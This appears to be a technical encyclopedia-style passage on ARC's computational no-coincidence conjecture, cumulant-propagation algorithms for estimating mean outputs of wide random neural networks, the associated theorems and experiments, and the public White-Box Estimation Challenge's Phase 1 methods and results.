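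The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. Each circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The coincidence, P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and in a random circuit each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none of them does is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

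For n = 20, this probability is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰. There are fewer than 10⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ circuits of the size ARC suggests, so one wouldn't expect any of them to have the property by chance. Some circuits do have it, such as the one that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into ones. The reason is obvious in that case, and ARC conjectures that whenever a circuit has the property, there is a reason that a program can check.

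More exactly, there should be a fast program V that takes a circuit C and a piece of advice and accepts or rejects. Whenever P(C) is true, some advice of length polynomial in the size of the circuit makes V accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. V can make mistakes on the other 1%, so the advice doesn't have to be a proof. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Hardly any complexity theorists believe this, and those at ARC don't either. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with an extra assumption, the 99% version implies much stronger versions of itself.

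One reader argued in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle* that most true statements about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program, so some surprising statements will also lack one. ARC answered that it expects explanations only for coincidences too unlikely to occur by chance among all the circuits considered. It had also looked at small circuits with the property and found an obvious reason each time. Small circuits are weak evidence about large ones, though, and ARC acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

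In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for a version of that conjecture for neural networks. They first needed random networks that behave like random functions, giving nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. They found that very wide, deep networks do this if and only if the activation function σ is nonlinear and averages to zero on Gaussian inputs, E[σ(z)] = 0.

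The reason is how the correlation between a unit's values on two different inputs changes from layer to layer. With ReLUs, a correlation of 0 becomes 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it continues towards 1. The ReLU's output is never negative, so it has a positive average that all inputs share. Subtracting that average, 1/√(2π), removes the shared part. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 and 0.36 over the next two layers and continues towards 0. Correlations also shrink towards 0 with tanh, because its positive and negative values balance.

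Dunbar and Aaronson's result relies on an approximation for wide networks. The remaining dependence between outputs shrinks only in proportion to 1/width, whereas for reversible circuits it is exponentially small. The result also concerns random draws of the weights, while the MSP concerns one network whose weights are known.

Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s gives an output whose n entries are all negative. As stated, this isn't rare, because each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of an all-negative output. A random network therefore has one such input on average, and about 37% of networks would have none if the outputs were independent. V would have to accept all of those networks, but it can accept only 1% of random networks. Checking only half of the output entries would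 fix this, because a random network would then have about 2^(n/2) inputs that make those entries all negative, and would almost always have at least one. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### What could refute the principle

The no-coincidence conjecture is precise enough to be disproved, and ARC says that a disproof might make it lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. Even a proof would leave the MSP open, since V only has to recognise one kind of coincidence and the MSP requires accurate estimates for every architecture.

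The MSP itself is in a worse position, because nobody can prove or disprove the general statement until someone defines "mechanistic". Everything new in the principle depends on that word, since ordinary sampling already meets the requirements on time and average accuracy. Checking whether a program uses random numbers doesn't determine whether it is mechanistic, because Winer allows them for choosing what to examine, and one of ARC's methods for #3-SAT simulates random walks.

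Particular cases can still be tested. Anyone can take an algorithm that clearly doesn't generalise from samples, run it on random half-spaces, and compare its error and running time with those of sampling. Success is solid evidence for the MSP on that one problem. Since a failure shows only that this algorithm isn't good enough, evidence against the MSP would have to come from problems that stay unsolved after serious attempts.

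ARC has named some hard cases. One is recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step. Even random weights can produce complicated structure in them, because such networks can in principle carry out any computation. In a still harder case, the network is replaced with a randomly chosen computer program, stopped after a million steps, and the estimator gets no advice. Every program has some chance of being chosen, so the estimates would have to converge to the right answer for every program as the budget grows, and the estimator would probably have to search for structure by itself.

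Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find a network's learned structure and use it in an estimate. He says continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

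## A proved advantage over sampling for wide random networks (2026)

A network with random weights has no learned structure, so an estimator doesn't need advice. Wu and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently wide networks of this kind, an algorithm that reads the weights can match the accuracy of sampling with far less computation. ARC's May 2026 summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Training starts from random weights, so a method that follows a network through training has to handle them first.

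### A mean that depends on the particular weights

The network is an MLP with no biases, L hidden layers, and n units in every layer, including the input and output. Each weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard choice that keeps ReLU activations about the same size from layer to layer. The task is to estimate the average of each output over standard Gaussian inputs, given the weights.

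Averaged over all possible weights, the mean output is zero, because flipping the signs in the last matrix flips the output. But the mean output of a particular network is usually far from zero. With one hidden layer, the input to each hidden unit has a variance of about 2, so each ReLU has an average output of about 0.564. The last matrix sums n of these averages with random weights, so the mean output has a typical size of 0.80. The output varies around that mean with a standard deviation of about 1.17. Guessing zero for every network is therefore about as accurate as averaging the outputs of two random runs.

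To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total.

### How far from Gaussian the activations are

Each unit's input is a sum of n terms with random weights, so it is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Small covariances and higher-order cumulants remain, and the algorithm needs to track only the ones large enough to affect the answer.

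In the first layer, the covariance between the inputs to units i and j is the sum of W_ia × W_ja over all n inputs a. If i and j are the same unit, the sum has n squares that average 2/n, so it equals 2. If they are different units, the n products have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about 2/√n in size. Dividing by the variance of 2 gives a typical correlation between two units of about 1/16 at width 256.

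Wu and colleagues extended this to all layers and all orders. The average square of an order-r cumulant is at most of order 1/nʳ⁻¹, unless every unit in it appears an even number of times, in which case it can be of order 1/nʳ⁻². Ignoring constants, the typical sizes are:

| Cumulant of the units' inputs | Typical size | At n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, κ(zᵢ, zᵢ) | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance, κ(zᵢ, zⱼ) | 1/√n | 1/16 |
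| Third-order, κ(zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ) | 1/n | 1/256 |
| Fourth-order in pairs, κ(zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ, zⱼ) | 1/n | 1/256 |
| Other fourth-order | 1/n^(3/2) | 1/4,096 |

To reach a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ, the algorithm can drop every cumulant whose average square is that small or smaller. It must keep all cumulants up to order K. If K is odd, it must also account for the paired cumulants of order K + 1, which are the variances when K = 1. It needs only their sum (the full trace), a single number, because the next layer's random weights mix the units together.

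### The two steps in each layer

The algorithm refines the cumulant propagation that ARC introduced in 2022. It starts with the cumulants of the input, whose means are zero, variances are one and other cumulants are all zero. It then calculates how each weight matrix and activation function in turn changes the cumulants.

The matrix step is exact for the cumulants it receives, as in covariance propagation. Third-order cumulants follow the same pattern as the covariance matrix WΣWᵀ, with three copies of W instead of two:

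new κ(i, j, k) = Σ W_ia W_jb W_kc × old κ(a, b, c), summed over all a, b and c.

A table of order-K cumulants has nᴷ entries. Multiplying in one copy of W at a time takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations, more than any other part of the basic algorithm.

The activation step uses a Hermite expansion, which rewrites the activation function in terms of the Hermite polynomials from ARC's work on half-spaces. For a standard Gaussian input z, the expansion of the ReLU begins

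ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

Each unit has its own expansion, based on a Gaussian with that unit's estimated mean and variance. Without the factor 1/k!, the kth coefficient is the average of the function's kth derivative. For a ReLU, the first three coefficients are therefore its mean output, the probability that its input is positive, and the density of its input at zero.

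To find a cumulant of several units' outputs, the algorithm takes a term from each unit's expansion and links the terms through cumulants of the inputs. It then sums over the ways of linking them that connect all the units. Wu and colleagues draw each way of linking the terms as a diagram, and the sizes in the table determine which diagrams matter. With two Gaussian inputs, the sum is the power series in their covariance c that ARC's earlier estimates used. At K = 2, the algorithm keeps only the term in c. At K = 3, it adds the c² term and terms from the third-order and paired fourth-order cumulants.

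### Variances need separate treatment

Cutting the series short works only when the units are different. For a single unit with a standard Gaussian input, the first term alone gives an output variance of 0.25 and the first two terms give 0.330, while the true variance is 0.341. These errors don't shrink as the network gets wider, because a unit's correlation with itself is always 1. For two different units with a correlation of 1/16, the second term is only 2% of the first.

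Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by expanding powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. The variance is E[ReLU(z)²] − E[ReLU(z)]². For a Gaussian input, both averages have exact formulas, which here give 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341. A third-order cumulant with a repeated unit has a similar rule. If Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the outputs of two units,

κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = κ(Xᵢ², Xⱼ) − 2κ(Xᵢ)κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

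The cumulants on the right involve no repeated units, so the short series is accurate for them. Wu and colleagues use the term "power cumulants" for cumulants of powers, such as κ(Xᵢ², Xⱼ).

### The algorithm at K = 1 and K = 2

At K = 1, the algorithm carries a mean for each unit and a single number s, the average variance:

1. Start with all means at 0 and s = 1.
2. Multiply the means by the weight matrix. Set each unit's input variance to s times the sum of the squares of its incoming weights.
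3. Treat each unit's input as Gaussian, and compute the mean and the mean square of its ReLU output.
4. Keep the new means. Subtract each squared mean from the corresponding mean square, and set s to the average of the results.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, then multiply the means by the last matrix to get the estimate.

At K = 2, the full covariance matrix Σ replaces s. The matrix step computes WΣWᵀ, and the output variances still come from the exact formulas. For two different units, the algorithm estimates the covariance of their outputs with the first term of the series, which is the covariance of their inputs multiplied by each input's probability of being positive.

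Keeping only the first term can make the estimate worse in a narrow network. For the tiny network y = ReLU(|x| − 1), with the biases added to the means, the true mean is 0.167, while K = 1 gives 0.238 and K = 2 gives 0.088. K = 2, which tracks the covariance, is slightly less accurate because the inputs to the two hidden units have a correlation of −1, so the later terms matter.

### Keeping the largest table in factored form

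For K = 3, the matrix step of the basic algorithm takes about n⁴ operations because it works with an n × n × n table. The factorized version never writes this table out. Many of the third-order cumulants that an activation step creates are chains of two covariances, such as one between i and j times one between j and k. A table of such chains can be written as a sum of products,

Σₜ A_it B_jt C_kt,

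averaged over the possible orders of i, j and k. To apply the weights to the whole table, it is enough to multiply the matrices A, B and C by W. The other contributions can take the same form, so the final estimate is identical to that of the basic algorithm.

Each layer adds 6n products to the sum, so a network of width 256 has 6,144 products after four layers. The matrix step takes longer in each successive layer, so the total computation grows as n³L² instead of n⁴L. For any K of at least 3, it grows as nᴷL² instead of nᴷ⁺¹L.

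Constants absorb most of this saving at realistic sizes. The leading terms of the published operation counts give the following totals for a ReLU network of width 256 with four hidden layers:

| K | Basic version, FLOPs | Factorized version, FLOPs | Random runs for the lower FLOP count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million | same | 1.7 |
| 2 | 480 million | same | 730 |
| 3 | 57 billion | 11 billion | 16,000 |
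| 4 | 9.3 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 3.2 million |

Factorizing therefore reduces the computation about fivefold here, not 256-fold. In a deep enough network of the same width, the factorized version takes more computation than the basic one.

Wu and colleagues also tested an augmented version, which keeps more of the cumulants of order K + 1. It reduces the error by a constant factor but does not change how the error scales with width. For K of 3 or more, it has the same leading term in its operation count as the basic algorithm. Researchers can therefore adjust the amount of computation in smaller steps than by changing K alone.

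### The two theorems

The first theorem covers MLPs with a fixed number of hidden layers, fixed polynomial activation functions, and independent Gaussian weights of variance 2/n. The error tolerance ε is at most 1 and may shrink as the width n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. As n tends to infinity, the estimator G satisfies

E_θ[(G(θ, ε) − E_X[M_θ(X)])²] = O(ε²)

for each output, and runs in time O(n²/ε²). The outer average is over the random weights θ, and the inner one is over Gaussian inputs X. O(ε²) means at most a constant times ε², where the constant can depend on the depth and the activation functions but not on n.

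The second theorem also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². Under this condition, the running time falls to O(n/ε²). The first theorem's running time grows with width at the same rate as sampling's, and the second's grows more slowly by a factor of n.

These running times follow from the choice of K. The mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ, so the algorithm uses the smallest whole number K for which 1/nᴷ ≤ ε². If ε² is just below 1/nᴷ⁻¹, K − 1 would almost be enough, but the algorithm has to use K, which gives more accuracy than necessary. The basic version then takes nᴷ⁺¹ operations, or about n²/ε², and the factorized version takes nᴷ, or about n/ε².

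With n = 256 and ε² = 1/n², the algorithm can use K = 2. Ignoring constants, the comparison is

sampling: n²/ε² = n⁴ ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹ operations,
cumulant propagation: n/ε² = n³ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷ operations.

The advantage can be larger when the tolerance matches a whole number K. At ε² = 1/n³, the factorized algorithm still takes about n³ operations, while sampling takes n⁵.

### How the proof works

The proof first bounds the cumulants' true sizes. The average of a product of independent Gaussian weights is nonzero only if the weights pair up. Each pair contributes a factor of 2/n, and each free sum over units a factor of n. Counting these factors gives the power of n for any combination of cumulants.

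The rest of the proof goes through the network layer by layer. Suppose the errors in the estimated cumulants entering a layer are of order 1/n^(K/2) or smaller. Multiplying by random weights preserves this bound. The activation step drops only diagrams that are also this small, so the bound still holds afterward. The constants can grow at every layer, but the order of the error stays the same as long as the depth is fixed.

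Polynomial activation functions simplify the argument because their Hermite expansions have finitely many terms, unlike the ReLU's. For functions with infinite expansions, Wu and colleagues expect each truncated diagram sum to become accurate as the width grows, though they don't expect the full sum to converge at any fixed width. Proving this would require bounding the sum of the dropped terms, and some of the ReLU's Hermite coefficients grow without bound as a unit's variance approaches zero. They believe the theorems extend to general activation functions, but the proof doesn't yet cover the ReLU networks in their main experiments.

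### Not a certificate

The theorems are average-case guarantees, so they don't certify any single network, and the estimator doesn't indicate which networks it gets badly wrong. Sampling is better in this respect because the spread of the sampled outputs gives an estimate of the error for the network at hand. Checking cumulant propagation against a few thousand random inputs could reveal a large error, but not one smaller than the sampling error.

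Even the bound on the average error has no numerical value at width 256, because the theorems don't give the constants. ARC acknowledges that only experiments can determine how well the algorithm works at a particular width.

The result also covers only part of what the matching sampling principle requires. The principle sets no limit on how small ε can be for a given network, whereas the theorems let ε shrink only as the network gets wider. At a fixed width, more random runs always reduce the expected error, but raising K is not guaranteed to. Wu and colleagues leave open whether any mechanistic estimator can match sampling in this case.

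### Measured against sampling

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers. For each setting, Wu and colleagues averaged the squared error over all outputs and five random networks. They estimated the true means from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs, enough to measure normalised errors down to about 10⁻¹⁰.

At width 256, the factorized versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. With four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude.

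Evenly spaced inputs explain little of this advantage. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random inputs with points spread more evenly through the input space, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

In wide networks, the error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, as the theory predicts. In narrow networks, a higher K could make the estimate worse, especially in deep ones. GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, and tanh gave similar results. The tanh networks needed biases, because without them every mean output would be zero by symmetry.

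For GELU and tanh, the program calculated averages for individual units by evaluating the activation function at 100 fixed points. Wu and colleagues admit that this is arguably not mechanistic, since it infers an average from selected values, and leave the question for later. The points cover a single unit's input rather than the inputs to the whole network, but this is another case where ARC's informal definition is hard to apply.

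The team tested the refinements to the 2022 algorithm by removing the power cumulants and the extra trace. Without them, the error stopped falling as the network got wider, and the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling. ARC says it found these refinements only after it set out to outperform sampling.

Cumulant propagation compares more favourably with sampling in FLOPs than in running time. On Nvidia's B200 GPUs, it still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers, but it often lost in deeper ones. Most of the running time went on a small fraction of the operations, which the team had implemented inefficiently in Python. The code also repeats work that the FLOP counts leave out. For example, it computes both κ(z₁, z₂, z₃) and κ(z₃, z₂, z₁), which are equal. Leaving out repeated work reduces the FLOP count for the basic matrix step about sixfold at K = 4. Wu and colleagues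 expect better code to close most of the gap, but they haven't written it.

### The effect of depth

Sampling's normalised error is 1/N at any depth, but errors in cumulant propagation build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its normalised error is at most

c_K × (L/n)ᴷ,

where c_K depends only on K. Their measurements at width 256 roughly agree with this for the larger depths they tried. The same ratio appears in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, which averages over random weights and finds that L/n acts as the network's effective depth.

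The formula accounts well for the measured advantages. Doubling the depth multiplies the error at K = 4 by 16 and the factorized algorithm's computation by about 3.5, while a random run takes about 1.7 times as long. The advantage should therefore shrink about 30-fold with each doubling, from 1,000 at two hidden layers to about 30 at four and roughly none at eight. At K = 3, it should shrink only about 15-fold per doubling, leaving a factor of about 4 at eight layers.

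A wider network would restore the advantage at any given depth. Nobody has proved that a mechanistic estimator can match sampling when depth grows with width, although Wu and colleagues believe that an algorithm whose error doesn't increase with depth is possible. ARC later launched a public contest on deeper networks.

### Rare events

To create a rare event, the team replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3, which varies from network to network. They tested the factorized algorithm at K = 3 on 205 random networks of width 256, each with three ReLU layers followed by the threshold. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs.

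With that many runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, or about two in a million. It remained the best method tested down to a probability of about two in 100 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than sampling's limit. Below that, no method was much better than guessing zero.

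Two of the other methods used random runs to fit a distribution to the threshold's input. The simpler one fitted a Gaussian, much as Wu and Hilton's Gaussian Logit Difference did for language models. Computing the mean and variance from the weights instead gave about the same accuracy, so most of the error came from assuming a Gaussian shape. The other method added a third cumulant estimated from the runs, which improved the results, and computing that cumulant from the weights improved them further.

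Sampling estimates the third cumulant imprecisely. For a nearly Gaussian quantity with variance 1, the standard error of the estimate from N runs is about √(6/N), or 0.03 with 5,695 runs. At four standard deviations above the mean, an error of that size changes the estimated tail probability by about a third.

The comparison left out importance sampling, which had outperformed every form of activation extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's experiments. It would be a natural method to include here, because the input distribution is a known Gaussian and the network's gradients can be computed. The rare events also suit estimation from cumulants, since they lie in the tail of a nearly Gaussian distribution. A trained network might have a rare behaviour that depends on a specific combination of features, which the cumulants up to third order could easily miss.

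### Training without samples

The estimates vary smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use them to train a network. Wu and colleagues tried this with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs.

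The team placed the two networks side by side and treated them as one larger network, with both halves receiving the same input. Cumulant propagation at K = 2 then estimated the means, variances and covariances of the outputs. If A is one of the teacher's outputs and B is the corresponding output of the student, their contribution to the loss is

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

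Ordinary training estimated the same loss from 36 random inputs per step, which took about as much computation as mechanistic distillation. After 256 steps, both methods had trained the student successfully, but mechanistic distillation was slightly less efficient.

One possible reason is that the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Another is that errors from random batches partly cancel over many steps, while the mechanistic estimate's consistent bias can keep pushing the weights in the wrong direction.

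At K = 2, part of this bias comes from how the algorithm estimates covariance. Suppose a student unit copies a teacher unit exactly, and both have a standard Gaussian input. Each output has a variance of 0.341, and their covariance is also 0.341, so their average squared difference is zero. The algorithm treats them as different units and keeps only the first term of the series, which gives a covariance of 0.25. The estimated average squared difference is then 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.18 instead of zero, even though the copy is exact.

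## A public contest on deeper random networks (2026)

ARC's cumulant propagation easily beat sampling in wide random networks with two to four hidden layers, but it lost most of that advantage by eight layers. In May 2026 ARC invited the public to do better in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it ran with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests. The contest allowed any method, including ordinary sampling, though ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling altogether.

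### The task and the score

An entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network without biases. It has to estimate the mean output of each unit in the last hidden layer over standard Gaussian inputs. The grader compares the estimates with averages from about a billion random runs. AIcrowd scores each network as

MSE × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the number of FLOPs the program uses and B is the budget, and then averages over networks. Lower scores are better. The original rules had 0.5 in place of 0.1, but participants in both phases report 0.1. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, the grader replaces its estimates for that network with zeros.

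Plain sampling gets the same score however many runs it makes, provided it uses at least a tenth of the budget. If each run has a variance of V and takes c FLOPs, k runs score

(V/k) × (ck/B) = Vc/B.

A sampler can therefore improve its score only by lowering the variance or the computation per run.

ARC and AIcrowd changed the networks twice:

| Round | Width n | Hidden layers L | Budget in FLOPs | L/n |
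|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2⁴¹, or 2.2 × 10¹² | 1/64 |

The budget in all three rounds covers about 65,000 runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) put the total prize money at more than $150,000, some of it for algorithmic ideas instead of scores.

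Wu and colleagues conjectured that the normalised error of order-K propagation grows like (L/n)ᴷ. If so, the error of third-order propagation should rise 64-fold from the warm-up to Phase 1 and then fall 512-fold in Phase 2.

### Why calculated means drift in deep networks

Sampling works well on deep ReLU networks because their outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer. In *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, the participant skibidi toilet (2026) measured the variance of one run at about 0.042 per unit in the Phase 1 networks, whereas guessing zero has an MSE of 0.91. One random run is therefore already a fair estimate, and averaging 65,000 runs reduces the MSE to 6.5 × 10⁻⁷.

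The same participant ran ARC's algorithm on these networks. Second-order propagation had an MSE of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵. It was as accurate as about 620 random runs and used as much computation as about 520. Third-order propagation was as accurate as 5,800 runs but used as much computation as 197,000, which was three times the budget.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), which collects results from the participants' write-ups, reports that nearly all of the second-order error comes from the means. One participant combined the true means with calculated variances at the last layer and got an MSE of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ for calculated means with true variances.

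When the calculated means entering a layer are slightly wrong, the weight matrix doubles the sum of their squared errors, because each error spreads over n units through weights of variance 2/n. The ReLU then multiplies each unit's error by the probability that the unit is on. In the first layer this probability is 1/2 for every unit, so the ReLUs cut the sum to a quarter and the layer as a whole halves it. By layer 32, most units are either almost always on, and pass their error along unchanged, or almost always off, and remove it. The ReLUs then only halve the sum, which cancels the doubling, so old errors persist while every layer adds new ones.

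Many of these errors are also in the same direction. The participant pscamillo found that multiplying all the second-order estimates by 0.992 cut the MSE to about a third. This improvement is plausible because a uniform 0.8% error in outputs of this size contributes about 6 × 10⁻⁵ to the MSE. Nobody had derived the factor 0.992 by the end of Phase 1.

Higher-order propagation helped less as depth increased. The participant hyojun_kwon found that ARC's third-order code improved accuracy 46-fold at 4 layers, presumably relative to second-order propagation, but only 1.3-fold at 32 layers, where it was also unstable. skibidi toilet's figures imply a larger improvement at 32 layers, about ninefold, but even that is small for 380 times as much computation. Fourth-order propagation ran out of memory.

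In hyojun_kwon's tests, the third-order error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 as the depth repeatedly doubled, compared with a factor of 8 per doubling in Wu and colleagues' conjectured formula. Another team, Puffi, fitted the growth as a power of depth and got exponents of 2.7 for third order and 4.1 for fourth, compared with 3 and 4 in the formula. The conjecture therefore seems roughly right up to 32 layers, which suggests that propagation becomes inaccurate in narrow, deep networks.

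Correcting the calculation partway through can make the final answer worse. In *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* (2026), jamesrahenry found that errors from different layers partly cancel, so removing one can leave another uncancelled. The participant trim_qewas replaced the calculated variances with the true ones and got an answer 8.5 times worse.

Replacing both the means and the covariances with their true values at every layer helps, but Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, still measured an MSE of 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, about what 52,000 random runs achieve. The remaining error comes from treating the inputs to the last ReLU as Gaussian, so improving the means and covariances alone cannot remove it.

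### Fixed directions instead of random inputs

The strongest published Phase 1 entries ran the network on a carefully chosen set of inputs. Without biases, doubling the input of a ReLU network doubles its output, so the mean splits into two parts:

E[M(x)] = E[‖x‖] × (average of M(u) over all directions u).

The average length of a 256-dimensional standard Gaussian input is 15.984, which leaves only the average over directions to estimate.

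In the plane, the four directions along the axes give the wrong average for some simple functions. For the fourth power of the first coordinate, they give 1/2 instead of 3/8. Adding the four diagonal directions gives the exact average, (2 × 1 + 4 × 1/4)/8 = 3/8.

A Kerdock set does the same in 256 dimensions. It consists of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, and any two axes from different sets have a dot product of ±1/16. Taking both directions along every axis gives 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 directions. Averaging over them is exact for every polynomial of degree five or less. At least four participants built the complete set, including skye_nygaard in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026).

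A ReLU network isn't a polynomial, so some error remains. skibidi toilet found that the Kerdock directions, together with exact corrections in the first two layers, reduced the variance per run from 0.042 to 0.018. Being exact up to degree six would require at least 2.9 million directions, 43 times as many.

Three arguments show that a better fixed set would hardly help. The simplest, from skibidi toilet, concerns the sixth-degree terms, the lowest-degree terms that the Kerdock set gets wrong. Their error depends on the sum of (u·v)⁶ over all pairs of directions. Each direction contributes 1 when paired with itself and 1 with its opposite, so any set of 66,048 directions that includes the opposite of each one has a sum of at least 132,096. The Kerdock set's sum is 132,354, only 0.195% higher.

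The participant ely2sh proved that the best way to combine sets of perpendicular axes is at equal angles. For very wide random networks of any depth, the expected squared error is a convex function of (u·v)², summed over pairs of directions u and v. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared dot products of one direction with all 256 axes of another set add up to 1. Because the function is convex, its sum over those axes is smallest when the squared dot products all equal 1/256, as they do in a Kerdock set.

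Kellen Heraty's result covers the most alternatives. For 32-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can improve on the Kerdock set's expected error by more than 0.0233%. Heraty checked this using computer arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds.

These results don't cover methods that adapt to the network. The participant andrei_bulzan gave the 129 sets of axes unequal weights, chosen with knowledge of the right answer. This removed about 96% of the error, and 82% of that improvement remained when the weights were tested on units that hadn't been used to choose them. But weights chosen using any statistic that a program could compute without the answer were nearly useless.

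The other large saving came from reducing the computation per run. Programs used a small number of pilot runs to find units that were almost always off, then skipped them in the main calculation. They also used Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies large matrices in fewer operations than usual. On 100 fresh networks, skibidi toilet's program had an MSE of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ with 41% of the budget, for a score of 1.07 × 10⁻⁷. This score is six times better than that of plain sampling. Lower error and less computation contributed about equally to the improvement.

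Leaving out slightly more units can sharply increase the error. In ely2sh's program, raising the cutoff from 1 to 8 activations in 1,024 pilot runs hardly changed the error. Raising it to 16 doubled the error, although it made the layers only 7% narrower. Units that are active in about 1% of runs can evidently still affect the average a great deal.

### Using calculated means to correct a sample

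A calculation that is too inaccurate to use as the final estimate may still improve a sampler. Let X be an output and Y some quantity inside the network that is correlated with it. If the sample average of Y is higher than its true mean, the sample average of X is probably too high as well. The corrected estimate is

(sample average of X) − β × (sample average of Y − E[Y]).

Statisticians call Y a control variate. With the best β, it multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. hyojun_kwon used the activations at layer 6 as control variates, calculated their means from the weights, and cut the variance 2.4-fold, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76. *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), an entry of this kind, scored 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

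Choosing the layer involves a trade-off because activations in later layers correlate more strongly with the output but have less accurate calculated means. The participant mliston separated the two effects by supplying almost exact means. The correction then worked better at deeper layers, removing 45% of the error at layer 24. With calculated means, using deeper layers made the result worse.

With Kerdock directions, the easiest control variates don't help. If Y is a polynomial of degree five or less in the input direction, its average over the set is already exact, so the correction is zero. Heraty proved that this holds for every rotation of the set. Useful controls have to come from inside the network, where the activations are no longer low-degree polynomials.

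Team Puffi combined the two methods in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The team used Kerdock directions, calculated the activations' means through about nine layers, and fitted a rule for carrying the correction to the output. This reduced the MSE by 18% (95% confidence interval: 8% to 26%), and the entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸.

Averaging a calculated estimate with a sampled one helps less. If their errors are independent, with mean squares M for the calculated estimate and V for the sampled one, the best weighted average has an MSE of VM/(V + M). Reducing V by 10% therefore requires M to be at most 9V, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the Kerdock entries. The error of third-order propagation is nearly four times that limit. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) instead sampled through 31 layers and calculated the last one. This scored 5.0 × 10⁻⁷, worse than entries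 that sampled through every layer.

### A compressed fourth order

Team Puffi also entered a method that doesn't run the network, described in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*. The method keeps ARC's third-order propagation but replaces the enormous table of fourth-order cumulants with a few patterns of change in the covariances. If the variances of many units rise and fall together from one input to the next, a few numbers describing that shared variation can determine much of the table. The team borrowed the mathematics from cosmology.

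On 30 fresh networks with 32 layers, the method's error was 77% lower than that of third-order propagation. It was also 48% lower than that of full fourth-order propagation, which took about 200 times as much computation. Much of the higher-order information was therefore redundant, and discarding most of it in the right form improved the estimate. The error was still 7.9 times that of Kerdock directions on the same networks. The entry scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about 2.5 times worse than plain sampling.

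### The Phase 1 leaderboard

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best Phase 1 methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The published accounts are consistent with this. For example, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026) describes an entry that changed from a covariance calculation to a sampler and ended with a score 23 times better.

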